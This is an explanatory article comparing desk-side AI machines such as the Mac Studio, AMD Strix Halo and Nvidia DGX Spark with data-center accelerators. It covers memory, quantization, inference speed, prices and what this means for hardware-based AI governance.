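# Desk-side AI machines and the line between consumer and data-center hardware

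## Consumer and data-center hardware, and why the difference matters to AI policy

A desk-side AI machine is a computer or graphics card that a person or small office can buy through retail or workstation channels, run on ordinary office power, and use to operate a large AI model without renting servers. A data-center accelerator is a chip built and sold for racks of AI servers, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200. Writers on AI policy have mostly treated the two as separate, and many proposals for governing AI through its hardware cover accelerators but not desk-side machines. Meanwhile, desk-side machines have become more capable. In August 2026, Apple (2026) introduced a desktop chip that can run language models "with hundreds of billions of parameters entirely on device". Parameters are the learned numbers that make up a model.

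Five kinds of machine are at issue:

- Apple's Mac Studio is a small desktop computer that Apple (2026) offers with up to 512 GB of memory; the version with the top chip, the M5 Ultra, starts at $5,499, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple just announced the new Mac Studio with M5 Ultra*.
- Strix Halo is the code name that AMD gave to a laptop chip, also found in mini-PCs, which comes with up to 128 GB and for which AMD (2026) has announced a 192 GB successor.
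- The DGX Spark is a compact desktop computer that Nvidia sells to AI developers, with up to 128 GB.
- Workstation graphics cards, such as Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, go into the desktop computers of engineers and designers and carry more memory than gaming cards do.
- The rebuilt RTX 4090 is a former flagship gaming card that Chinese factories take apart and reassemble with 48 GB of memory in place of the original 24.

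The Mac Studio, the Strix Halo machines and the DGX Spark have unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and the graphics chip both use directly. A graphics card has its own memory, soldered around its chip.

### The basic vocabulary

Training sets a model's parameters. A developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and keeps adjusting the parameters until the model predicts that text well. Inference is the use of the finished model. Someone types a prompt, and the model produces an answer one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word, and 100 tokens of English come to roughly 75 words.

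Training and inference take wildly different amounts of arithmetic. Engineers count arithmetic in FLOP (floating-point operations) and rate chips in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the first number to the distance a car has traveled, which makes the second its speed. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For inference, a common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from a model with 200 billion parameters costs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. That is some fifty billion times less. (A popular service answers so many people that its inference can still add up to far more than its training did. But that is a fact about the service, and one person with one copy of the model never gets near it.)

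A machine has to hold a model's parameters in memory before it can do any of this arithmetic. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a 200-billion-parameter model fills 400 GB. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, the same model fills 100 GB and fits in a computer with 128 GB of memory. Nvidia advertises the DGX Spark for models of up to 200 billion parameters, and a footnote in the datasheet from Nvidia (2026) specifies 4-bit models.

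A mixture of experts is a model design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Such a model might have 120 billion parameters but use only 5 billion of them, the active parameters, for any given token. It needs as much memory as a large model but only as much computation as a small one, which suits a machine with plenty of memory and modest speed. AMD advertises that GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that anyone can download and run, works on a 128 GB machine without the usual slowdown, and it credits newer model designs for this.

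Three kinds of memory matter here, and they differ mainly in bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from them. Bandwidth matters because the processor must read a model's active parameters from memory again for every token it generates. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks right beside the processor in data-center accelerators; an H100 in its usual server form reads more than 3 terabytes per second. Graphics cards use GDDR, which gives an RTX 4090 about 1 terabyte per second. LPDDR is low-power memory first made for phones and laptops. The DGX Spark uses it and reads 273 GB per second, according to the specifications in PNY's *XFusion Xpark GB10*. This ranking is loose because a manufacturer can connect many slow memory chips in parallel. Apple, for example, lists 1.2 terabytes per second for the M5 Ultra, more than the RTX 4090.

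### How makers keep their product lines apart

In mid-2024, heise online reported that an H100 cost well over 20,000 euros, while the fastest cards in Nvidia's GeForce gaming line cost about 2,000. This gap gives Nvidia a reason to stop data centers from using the cheaper cards. It has tried several ways to do so, and some have remained more effective than others.

One early barrier between consumer and data-center hardware was numerical precision. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers and games do not, so Nvidia could limit 64-bit arithmetic on GeForce cards without affecting gamers, while laboratories kept buying the expensive line. The limit later stopped mattering to a large class of customers because neural networks work well with much shorter numbers. These customers began filling data centers with gaming cards, as bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres*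 recounts.

Nvidia responded in late 2017 by rewriting the license for its driver, the software a graphics card needs to work. The new license prohibited "datacenter deployment" of GeForce cards, except for blockchain processing. The company said it had not built these cards with data centers in mind. Many observers, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use*, saw a way to make customers pay for the similar but more expensive server cards. Both explanations can be true. The February 2025 version of the license keeps the prohibition but drops the blockchain exception, and it also restricts GeForce software to cards that the user owns. The agreement does not define a data center, and the direct consequence of a breach is that the license ends and the customer must destroy all copies of the driver. The same card can run in a rack or under a desk,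 so the clause separates the two uses only by location, and it restrains only customers who care about their contract with Nvidia.

The remaining barriers, including memory size and cooling, are in the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB to 48GB AI card* explains that an RTX 4090 carries memory chips on one side of its circuit board, while Nvidia's professional and data-center boards can carry them on both. Gaming cards also tend to have large open fans that stir hot air around inside the case, which works for one card but works badly for eight packed together.

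AI servers depend on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between graphics chips, to make many chips work as one. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, lacks it. Tom's Hardware's *Gigabyte's RTX 4090 has Traces of NVLink* reports that Nvidia said it had wanted the transistors and chip area for other purposes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told journalists that the engineers wanted to use the space to "cram in as much AI processing as we could", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA kills NVLink support for Ada Lovelace, a silent death for SLI*.

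Some of these physical barriers are easier to remove than others. The conversion kit that Tom's Hardware describes costs about $142 in China and consists of a two-sided circuit board and a blower cooler, which suits workstations and servers with several cards. With the kit and memory chips, someone skilled at soldering can remove the memory and cooling barriers in one job. Nobody can add NVLink, because the chip itself does not support it.

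Not every maker wants a barrier between consumer and data-center hardware. Apple sells no data-center accelerator, so it has no more expensive product to protect by limiting memory in its computers. Nvidia markets the DGX Spark as similar to its larger machines. It ships with the same Linux distribution as Nvidia's other DGX systems and a high-speed networking port, so that a developer's desktop system matches the servers on which the work will eventually run. The server and workstation versions of the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell share an architecture, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Powers the AI Future with NVLink Fusion, RTX PRO Servers*.

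### Why policy looks to hardware

Governments, as well as buyers and sellers, want to use the distinction between consumer and data-center hardware. A government that wants some say over powerful AI could try to control the data, the algorithms, the researchers, the finished models or the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for starting with the chips.

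They begin by contrasting chips with algorithms and model parameters. Once a developer publishes an algorithm or a model's parameters, anyone can duplicate them at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. A chip is a physical object, so its owner can keep other people from using it, and computing time that one user takes is unavailable to everyone else. Chips are also easy to measure, because an inspector can count them and each has a known speed, memory capacity and link bandwidth.

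Advanced AI chips also come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A government that can influence these three companies therefore has influence over nearly everyone who wants to train a large model.

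Finally, big clusters are hard to hide. The paper's example is an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Such facilities can cover several football fields, and they need permits and power connections. The paper acknowledges that visibility has limits. An operator could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite picture of a building does not show which models are running in it.

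Regulators have several options because the chips can be counted, few companies supply them, and the clusters are visible. A regulator could keep a registry of AI chips, require cloud companies to report customers who train very large models, or cap the number of chips that can link together at full speed. It could also block chip exports to certain countries, as US export controls do.

These proposals usually exempt small machines. The first safeguard Sastry and colleagues list is to exclude consumer-scale computing and chips unrelated to AI. Part of the motive is privacy, since people conduct most of their lives through computers and few would want a regulator watching. Sastry and colleagues also estimated that data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, so rules limited to those chips would leave almost all computing alone. The exemption seemed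 unlikely to weaken the rules much, because they estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale that US rules then singled out, would cost at least $100 million in rented computing, which is more than any hobbyist or university laboratory spends.

The $100 million figure is a good reason to ignore desk-side machines when the worry is training, but it has no bearing on inference, where one downloaded copy may be all that a user wants. The paper predicted that hardware rules could not reliably reach someone running a few copies of a small model, and it favored controls on development partly because individual copies are so hard to find once they are in circulation. But it also put the hardware for running one copy of a trained model at "perhaps only a few dozen chips", and it predicted that small devices would not be suited to running the most powerful models. Apple now sells single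 computers for models with hundreds of billions of parameters and suggests linking several of them for the largest open-weight models. Those models may well be smaller and weaker than the best ones that companies keep on their own servers, so the 2024 prediction may still hold for the most powerful models, but it covers fewer models than it used to.

Sastry and colleagues warned that consumer computing and the computing that matters for AI policy might become "less separable over time". They noted that nothing fundamental prevents someone from training a model on many linked gaming cards, although they considered massively decentralized training infeasible at the time. If the two kinds of computing did merge, they wrote, governments might have to rely more on tools other than hardware.

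The definition is also hard to apply. The paper's term "AI chips" refers to "data center-grade, high-end chips targeted at AI use cases", which mostly describes the maker's intended market. A customs officer cannot measure that intention, and makers also advertise desk-side machines for AI, including the DGX Spark and, increasingly, the Mac Studio. A workable rule needs a checkable number: memory capacity, memory bandwidth, operations per second, or the speed of the links to other chips. A fully equipped Mac Studio already has more than six times the memory of an H100, which has 80 GB, so it remains to be seen which of the other measures, if any, still separates desk-side machines from data-center equipment.

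## How unified memory lets a small machine hold a very large model

A desktop computer with a graphics card has a large, fairly slow memory for the main processor and a separate small, fast one for the graphics chip. To run a language model on the card, the software copies the parameters into the card's memory over PCIe, the standard slot connection inside a PC, so the card's memory limits the size of the model. The RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, has 32 GB, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card, has 96 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15*. A 4-bit model with 200 billion parameters takes up 100 GB, which is slightly too big even for the workstation card, however much main memory the computer has.

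The software can split a model that is too big and leave some of it in main memory. It must then either send the missing parameters across PCIe for every token, at around 64 GB per second on a recent PC, or have the main processor do that share of the arithmetic, and neither works well. AMD's *Uniform x86 Cores for Real-Time AI*, which argues for unified memory in industrial computers, says such copying adds delay and uses power, bandwidth and memory capacity, the last presumably because the same data then exists twice.

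With unified memory, the software loads the parameters once, and the graphics chip reads them in place. In a Strix Halo machine, a third processor for AI tasks shares the same memory. Tom's Hardware reports AMD's claim that the low-power Strix Halo chip can run AI workloads up to 2.2 times as fast as an RTX 4090. The claim makes sense only for a model too large for the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory, because the card reads its memory about four times as fast as Strix Halo does and should run faster on any model that fits on both.

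The graphics chip can't use all of the shared memory, because the operating system and other programs need some of it. On AMD's own 128 GB mini-PC, the graphics chip can use 75 percent of the available memory by default, or about 94 GB, and users can change this limit with a slider. On the 192 GB successor, it can use up to 160 GB. Buyers have to choose the amount of memory when they buy the machine, because Apple, AMD's partners and Nvidia solder the memory chips in place.

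### How slow memory chips add up to a fast memory

Sharing a pool would help little if the graphics chip had to read it at the speed of ordinary PC memory. Makers get around this by reading many chips at once. The bus is the set of wires between processor and memory, and its width is the number of bits that it carries at the same moment:

bandwidth in bytes per second = bus width in bits × transfers per second ÷ 8

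AMD's specification sheet for the Ryzen AI Max PRO 490, a successor to Strix Halo, lists a 256-bit bus and LPDDR5X memory that makes 8.533 billion transfers per second, which gives a bandwidth of 273 GB per second. A typical PC has a 128-bit bus and would get half that bandwidth from the same type of memory. The DGX Spark has the same bus width and bandwidth as the AMD chip, according to Notebookcheck.

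Apple uses a wider memory bus. The M5 Max, the smaller of the two Mac Studio chips, reads up to 614 GB per second, which is what a 512-bit bus would deliver at 9.6 billion transfers per second. That width is a guess from the arithmetic, since Apple's announcement doesn't give it. To make an M5 Ultra, Apple joins two M5 Max chips, which doubles both the bus width and the bandwidth. The connection between the two halves carries over 4.4 terabytes per second, more than three times what the memory can supply. Graphics cores on one half can therefore read memory attached to the other without the connection slowing them down, and software can treat the two halves as one processor.

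HBM in data-center accelerators uses a much wider bus, 5,120 bits on an H100. That many wires only work over very short distances, so the memory stacks have to sit close to the processor on a shared piece of silicon. This is expensive and leaves room for only a few stacks. LPDDR chips are easier to place and cheaper per gigabyte, so a fully equipped Mac Studio has far more memory than an H100, but only about a third of the bandwidth.

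### How much memory a model needs

Whether a model fits depends on a short sum:

memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + KV cache + overhead

The first term is the size of the parameters in bytes. The KV cache (key-value cache) stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, that most of the model's layers compute for each token. Keeping these lists in memory means the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the context, which is the prompt plus the answer so far. Overhead covers intermediate results, the program that runs the model and the operating system, and usually takes at least several gigabytes.

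The cache can take up more memory than the parameters. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, and each stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, this comes to about 330 kilobytes per token, or 43 GB for the full context of roughly 131,000 tokens, compared with 35 GB for the parameters at 4 bits.

Newer designs need much less memory for this cache. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compresses each token's keys and values into 576 numbers per layer. It therefore needs about 70 kilobytes per token and 9 GB for the same context, although it has almost ten times as many parameters. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 93 layers, but only 24 of them keep a cache that grows with the context, while the other 69 keep a fixed-size summary.

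DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, each have 671 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, either model takes 671 × 4 ÷ 8, or about 336 GB. With 9 GB of cache and some overhead, it fits in a 512 GB Mac Studio with plenty of memory to spare, but not in a 256 GB one.

This calculation slightly underestimates the memory needed, because "4-bit" models nearly always use more than 4 bits per parameter. Nvidia's NVFP4 format attaches an 8-bit scaling factor to every 16 parameters, which brings the average to 4.5 bits, and developers tend to keep the most sensitive parts of a model in formats that use more bits. Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model from Meta, has 816 billion parameters and should take 408 GB at 4 bits each. According to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, the NVFP4 version takes about 493 GB, which works out at 4.8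 bits per parameter.

That difference decides whether the model fits on one machine. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Muse Spark Open "runs great on new Mac Studios", and it does need more than one. The 493 GB plus working memory is too much for a single 512 GB machine, as Apple's machine learning team acknowledges, and Meta's setup guide calls for two 512 GB machines or four with 256 GB. At the same 4.8 bits, the 671-billion-parameter model would take about 405 GB and would still fit on one.

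The models in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection have about one trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, the parameters alone take 1,000 GB. Two 512 GB Mac Studios have 1,024 GB between them, which leaves only 24 GB for two operating systems, the cache and everything else, so a user would want a third machine or fewer bits per parameter. At exactly 4 bits, the parameters would take 500 GB and almost fit in one machine. At a more realistic 4.8 bits, they would take 600 GB and need two.

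Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to its model card. When Moonshot AI announced the model in July 2026, it described Kimi K3 as the first open model to reach that size. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes, and the published weights come to roughly 1.6. Four 512 GB Mac Studios, which cost about $89,000 in total, have enough memory for that. Fitting the model into one would mean shrinking it to less than 1.5 bits per parameter, before leaving any room for the cache. Dell's catalog on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, pairs Kimi K3 with a server full of Nvidia B300 data-center chips.

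The same sum is useful for checking advertised model sizes. AMD (2026) rates its 128 GB machine for models of up to 200 billion parameters and its 192 GB machine for up to 300 billion. At exactly 4 bits, those models take 100 and 150 GB. The 200-billion model would exceed the default 94 GB limit, so the user would have to raise the limit with the slider. The 300-billion model would leave 10 GB of the graphics side's 160 GB for the cache, and at 4.8 bits it would take about 180 GB and not fit. NVIDIA's *DGX Spark Available October 15* offers 405 billion parameters on two linked machines, which leaves more room because the model takes about 203 of 256 GB at exactly 4 bits. These ratings are best read as upper limits for short conversations.

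### What quantization costs in accuracy

All of this depends on models still working well at 4 bits. A 16-bit parameter can take about 65,000 values, a 4-bit one 16, a 3-bit one 8, and a 2-bit one 4. Quantization rounds each parameter to the nearest available value, and a scaling factor shared by a small group of parameters stretches or shrinks those values to suit the group. This leaves every parameter slightly wrong, but many of the errors cancel out when the model adds up thousands of products. With fewer available values the errors are larger, and at some point the model's answers get worse.

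That point seems to lie just below 4 bits. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded the parameters of Meta's Llama 2 models while protecting the most influential parameters, then measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. For the 70-billion-parameter version, perplexity rose by about 3 percent at 4 bits and about 13 percent at 3 bits.

Perplexity is an indirect measure, and a small rise could hide real damage to long chains of reasoning, where one wrong step can spoil the rest. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, using reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They found essentially no loss when they stored the parameters in 4 bits and did the arithmetic in 16. With fewer bits, accuracy was at serious risk, and the loss depended on the model's size and the task's difficulty. Both studies stop at 70 billion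 parameters. Larger models generally tolerate rounding better, so the results are, if anything, probably pessimistic for the larger models a Mac Studio can hold.

Some developers now train their models for 4 bits instead of rounding them afterward. From the fine-tuning stage onward, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with its parameters rounded to a 4-bit format, so the model learned to work with the rounding errors. Desk-side users and data centers download the same 4-bit parameters, and there is no more accurate 16-bit version. To fit an older 16-bit model on a smaller machine, a user can cut its size by almost three quarters with little loss of accuracy, but shrinking Kimi K3 means going below 4 bits, where accuracy falls.

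### What a buyer can order in late 2026

Anyone can order these machines, but they have become much more expensive. Apple opened orders for the 512 GB Mac Studio on October 28 at $22,299, with delivery in late November or early December, as Miller reported in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). A 512 GB Mac Studio with the previous chip cost $9,499 in 2025, according to TechRadar. Apple withdrew that option in March 2026 during a worldwide memory shortage, so for about seven months it sold no machine with that much memory. Going from 96 to 256 GB costs $4,000, and going from 256 to 512 GB costs another $11,500, so two 256 GB machines are now slightly cheaper than one with 512 GB. The smaller M5 Max version starts at $2,499, according to 9to5Mac, though the 128 GB configuration costs more.

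The DGX Spark, which launched at $3,999, has also become more expensive. NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) raised the price to $4,699 and attributed the increase to memory supply. Funk reported in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (2026) that the price had reached $6,995 by October. NVIDIA's partners now also sell a version with half the memory for $4,999, $1,000 more than the full version cost at launch.

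In June, AMD's own Strix Halo desktop, the Ryzen AI Halo, had 128 GB of memory and cost $3,999 (Khullar, 2026, *AMD challenges Nvidia's DGX Spark with $3,999 Ryzen AI Halo*). Its 192 GB successor starts at $7,299 (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495*).

The DGX Station, which Nvidia designs and other companies build and sell, costs far more than these machines. MSI's version has been shipping since August through ordinary resellers, including the online shop Newegg, according to Hartware's *MSI XpertStation WS300 Based on NVIDIA DGX Station Now Available* (2026). Supermicro's costs $92,887, according to TechRadar's *Supermicro just launched a $93,000 AI desktop*, and HP's starts at $132,000, according to Leong's *HP ZGX Fury Packs 748GB RAM And NVIDIA GB300 Starting At $132,000* (2026).

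The 748 GB of memory that all three makers advertise is the total of two pools: 252 GB of HBM on the graphics chip and 496 GB of LPDDR on the main processor. A fast link lets either chip read both pools, so a program can treat them as one, but the graphics chip reads its own HBM many times faster than the LPDDR. Nvidia promotes the machine for models with a trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes at least 500 GB, so about half of it would have to be stored in the LPDDR.

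The table compares these machines with an H100 and Blackwell Ultra, a current Nvidia data-center chip. Apple's launch announcement includes no power figure for either Mac.

| Machine or chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Price | Price reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1.2 TB/s | – | $22,299 | Miller |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | up to 128 GB | up to 614 GB/s | – | from $2,499, with less memory | 9to5Mac |
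| AMD Ryzen AI Halo (Strix Halo) | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 120 W, chip only | $3,999 in June 2026 | Khullar |
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo (successor) | 192 GB | 273 GB/s | up to 120 W, chip only | from $7,299 | Lilly |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 240 W power supply | $6,995 | Funk |
| DGX Station (Supermicro) | 252 GB HBM and 496 GB LPDDR | about 7 TB/s and 0.4 TB/s | 1,600 W power supply | $92,887 | TechRadar |
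| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB HBM | 3.35 TB/s | up to 700 W, chip only | over €20,000 in mid-2024 | heise online |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | up to 288 GB HBM | 8 TB/s | up to 1,400 W, chip only | sold in servers | – |

The DGX Station is hard to classify as either consumer or data-center hardware. Its graphics chip is a Blackwell Ultra, a data-center accelerator, with slightly less memory than the standard version. The liquid-cooled machine weighs 88 pounds, but it fits under a desk, and its 1,600-watt power supply is just within what an ordinary American wall socket can deliver. HP's version also fits in a server rack.

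Memory capacity is a poor way to separate consumer from data-center hardware. Any limit low enough to cover the H100 would also cover a $3,999 mini-PC, and raising it to exclude the 512 GB Mac Studio would exclude both data-center chips in the table.

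## How fast desk-side machines run large models

A machine can hold a model and still run it too slowly to be useful. The speed it needs depends on how many people are using it. People read English at roughly five tokens per second, so a machine that generates ten per second stays ahead of one reader. A company that serves the same model to the public has to stay ahead of hundreds of readers at once on each group of chips.

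### Prefill and decode

A language model answers in two stages. In the first, prefill, the machine processes the prompt and builds the KV cache. It has all the prompt's tokens from the start, so it can read a block of parameters from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. The machine does so much arithmetic for each byte it reads that computing power limits the speed of prefill. Willison explains in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* that the user experiences this stage as the wait for the first word.

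During decode, the machine writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the machine has to read the active parameters from memory again for every token. At 4 bits, a byte holds two parameters and each parameter needs two operations, so decoding for one user takes about four operations per byte. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* puts the Spark's realistic peak at about 500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, half the advertised figure. That is still around 1,800 operations for every byte its memory can deliver, so the graphics cores are idle for most of decode.

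Measurements show the same pattern. Nvidia gave LMSYS, the group behind the model-serving software SGLang, early access to a DGX Spark, and LMSYS ran 8-bit versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on it. These models are dense, meaning that every parameter is active for every token. LMSYS's *NVIDIA DGX Spark In-Depth Review* reports 7,991 tokens per second in prefill and 20.5 in decode for the 8-billion-parameter version, and 803 and 2.7 for the 70-billion version. At two operations per parameter per token, the prefill speeds equal about 128 and 112 trillion operations per second. At one byte per parameter, the decode speeds equal about 164 and 189 GB per second. Although the larger model is almost nine times the size of the smaller one, the machine calculated at nearly the same rate in both prefills and read memory at nearly the same rate in both decodes.

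### The bandwidth ceiling

This gives a simple upper limit for one user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 use 37 billion of their 671 billion parameters for each token. At 4 bits, that is 18.5 GB per token. The M3 Ultra, Apple's previous top desktop chip, reads 819 GB per second, and Apple gives the M5 Ultra 1.2 terabytes, about 50 percent more. The ceilings are then:

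- M3 Ultra: 819 ÷ 18.5 ≈ 44 tokens per second
- M5 Ultra: 1,200 ÷ 18.5 ≈ 65 tokens per second
- DGX Spark: 273 ÷ 18.5 ≈ 15 tokens per second

The last figure only illustrates what that bandwidth allows, because a single Spark can't hold the model. The mixture-of-experts design greatly raises the speed ceiling. A dense model of the same total size would have to read all 336 GB for every token, and the M3 Ultra's ceiling would fall to 2.4 tokens per second.

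Real machines run well below these ceilings. Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* reports 21.1 tokens per second for a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on one M3 Ultra, just under half the theoretical 44. Each token took 47 milliseconds, whereas reading 18.5 GB at full speed would take 23.

A rough calculation can account for the difference. At a more realistic 4.8 bits per parameter, the reading time rises to 27 milliseconds. Memory also never quite reaches its rated speed. The Spark reached 60 to 70 percent of its rating in the LMSYS tests, and at 70 percent the M3 Ultra would need about 39 milliseconds. The remaining 8 milliseconds or so could come from reading the KV cache and from fixed overhead. Nearly all of the model's 61 layers contain 256 experts, small sub-networks of which a token uses eight. The model selects those eight only when it reaches the layer, and the machine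 then has to start many small reads and multiplications, each with its own delay.

These fixed overheads take up a larger share of the time when memory is faster. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) compared a MacBook Pro, which has a memory bandwidth of 614 GB per second, with an RTX PRO 6000 card, which has nearly 1.8 TB per second. Both ran a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an Alibaba model with 10 billion active parameters. With a context of about 32,000 tokens, the laptop wrote 54.9 tokens per second and the card 91.3. Going by the size of the model file, the laptop reached about half of the maximum speed its bandwidth allows, and the card less than a third. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* tested an older Mac Studio that had twice the bandwidth of the DGX Spark's chip but wrote only 27 to 82 percent more tokens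 per second.

Speculative decoding can get a machine past the ceiling. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass over its parameters, so each correct guess saves a pass. LMSYS got up to twice the speed this way on the Spark. Some newer models have a built-in version called multi-token prediction. With these methods, the formula still limits how often a machine can go through the parameters, but the number of tokens it gets from each pass depends on how predictable the text is.

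### What independent tests found

The DGX Spark is much slower than a graphics card on models that fit on both. LMSYS ran GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and measured decode speeds of 49.7 tokens per second on the Spark, 205 on an RTX 5090 and 215 on an RTX PRO 6000. The gap in prefill was similar. LMSYS recommended the Spark for prototyping and experiments, but noted that its software was still immature and that the numbers might improve. They have since improved for some models. In an August 2026 run listed in *local ai registry*, a community collection of benchmarks, one Spark peaked at 47 tokens per second on DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed to about 3 bits per parameter.

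Strix Halo decodes at almost the same speed as the Spark. Tom's Hardware ran three models on both and on a Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip, using the open-source program llama.cpp. On GPT-OSS 120B, the Mac generated 1.5 times as many tokens per second as the Spark and 1.6 times as many as Strix Halo. Those ratios put the Spark about 7 percent ahead of Strix Halo, which matches its lead in memory bandwidth.

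The machines differ more clearly in prefill, the stage when they process the prompt. Tom's Hardware saw the Spark's chip finish a long-context job well before the Mac because it processed the prompt much faster, even though it wrote its answer more slowly. Buyers pay a lot for this speed. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) found 128 GB Strix Halo machines from $3,499.99 at the end of November, when an in-stock machine with the Spark's chip cost $7,901.

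In *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development*, Raschka ran a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a Spark Nvidia had lent him and on a rented H100, a data-center accelerator that costs about six times as much. With one prompt at a time, the Spark was roughly as fast as the H100 on simple prompts and faster on a set of 500 math problems. When he ran the problems in batches of 128, the H100 was clearly faster.

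The tie is weak evidence of how the two machines compare on large models. At 16 bits, a 0.6-billion-parameter model takes only 1.2 GB, so the H100's ceiling would be nearly 2,800 tokens per second. Raschka's code was deliberately simple, and with a model this small, software overhead probably limited both machines, keeping the H100 far below the speed its memory and arithmetic would allow.

The first independent results for the M5 Ultra came out in September 2026. Lawton (2026), in *Mac Studio M5 Ultra vs M3 Ultra*, gave a Python debugging task to two Macs with 256 GB of memory each. Running Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter mixture of experts that took up 109 GB, the M5 Ultra generated 114 tokens per second, 66 percent faster than the M3 Ultra. With a dense 27-billion-parameter model, the gain was 42 percent. Memory bandwidth rose by 50 percent between the two chips, so bandwidth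 alone can't explain the 66 percent gain, and Lawton also warns against crediting everything to memory.

Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* likewise found the new machine faster than the DGX Spark at running local models, though the tested configuration costs considerably more, at $12,299.

User-submitted runs cover longer prompts, but under less controlled conditions. In RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ2e + MTP)* (2026), the machine ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, apparently at about 2 bits per parameter. Decode speed ranged from 28 to 114 tokens per second and didn't fall steadily as the context grew, probably because multi-token prediction was more accurate on some texts than on others. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026) used a 6-bit version of Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next.

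The table lists single-user results in tokens per second. The models, prompt lengths and software differ, so only rows with the same model allow a direct comparison of machines.

| Machine | Model | Prefill | Decode | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | Llama 3.1 70B, 8-bit | 803 | 2.7 | LMSYS |
| DGX Spark | GPT-OSS 20B, 4-bit | 2,053 | 49.7 | LMSYS |
| RTX PRO 6000 | GPT-OSS 20B, 4-bit | 10,108 | 215 | LMSYS |
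| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | Qwen3.5-122B, 4-bit, 32K context | 1,068 | 54.9 | Hardware Corner |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Qwen3.5-122B, 4-bit, 32K context | 2,582 | 91.3 | Hardware Corner |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, about 2-bit, 128K context | 2,051 | 92.4 | user run on RigBase |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next, 6-bit, 128K context | about 4,100 | 96.5 | user run on RigBase |

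### Why a full batch changes the comparison

The graphics cores are mostly idle during decode, so a machine can use them to serve other users. With batching, it reads a block of parameters once and applies it to one token from each of many conversations. The read takes as long as it would for one conversation, but the machine produces a token for each of them. Adding conversations increases the total tokens per second until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, or until the users' KV caches fill the memory.

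Desk-side machines, too, can produce more total output by handling several requests at once. When LMSYS raised the number of simultaneous requests on the Spark from 1 to 32, total output with the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 20.5 to 368 tokens per second, while each user's speed fell to 11.5. Output grew 18-fold for 32 times the requests, so the scaling was less than linear, although LMSYS calls it linear. Gains can be much smaller. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports tests by StorageReview in which the fastest machine for a single user wrote 19.8 tokens per second, while the best result for eight simultaneous requests was 40.0 in total, or 5 each.

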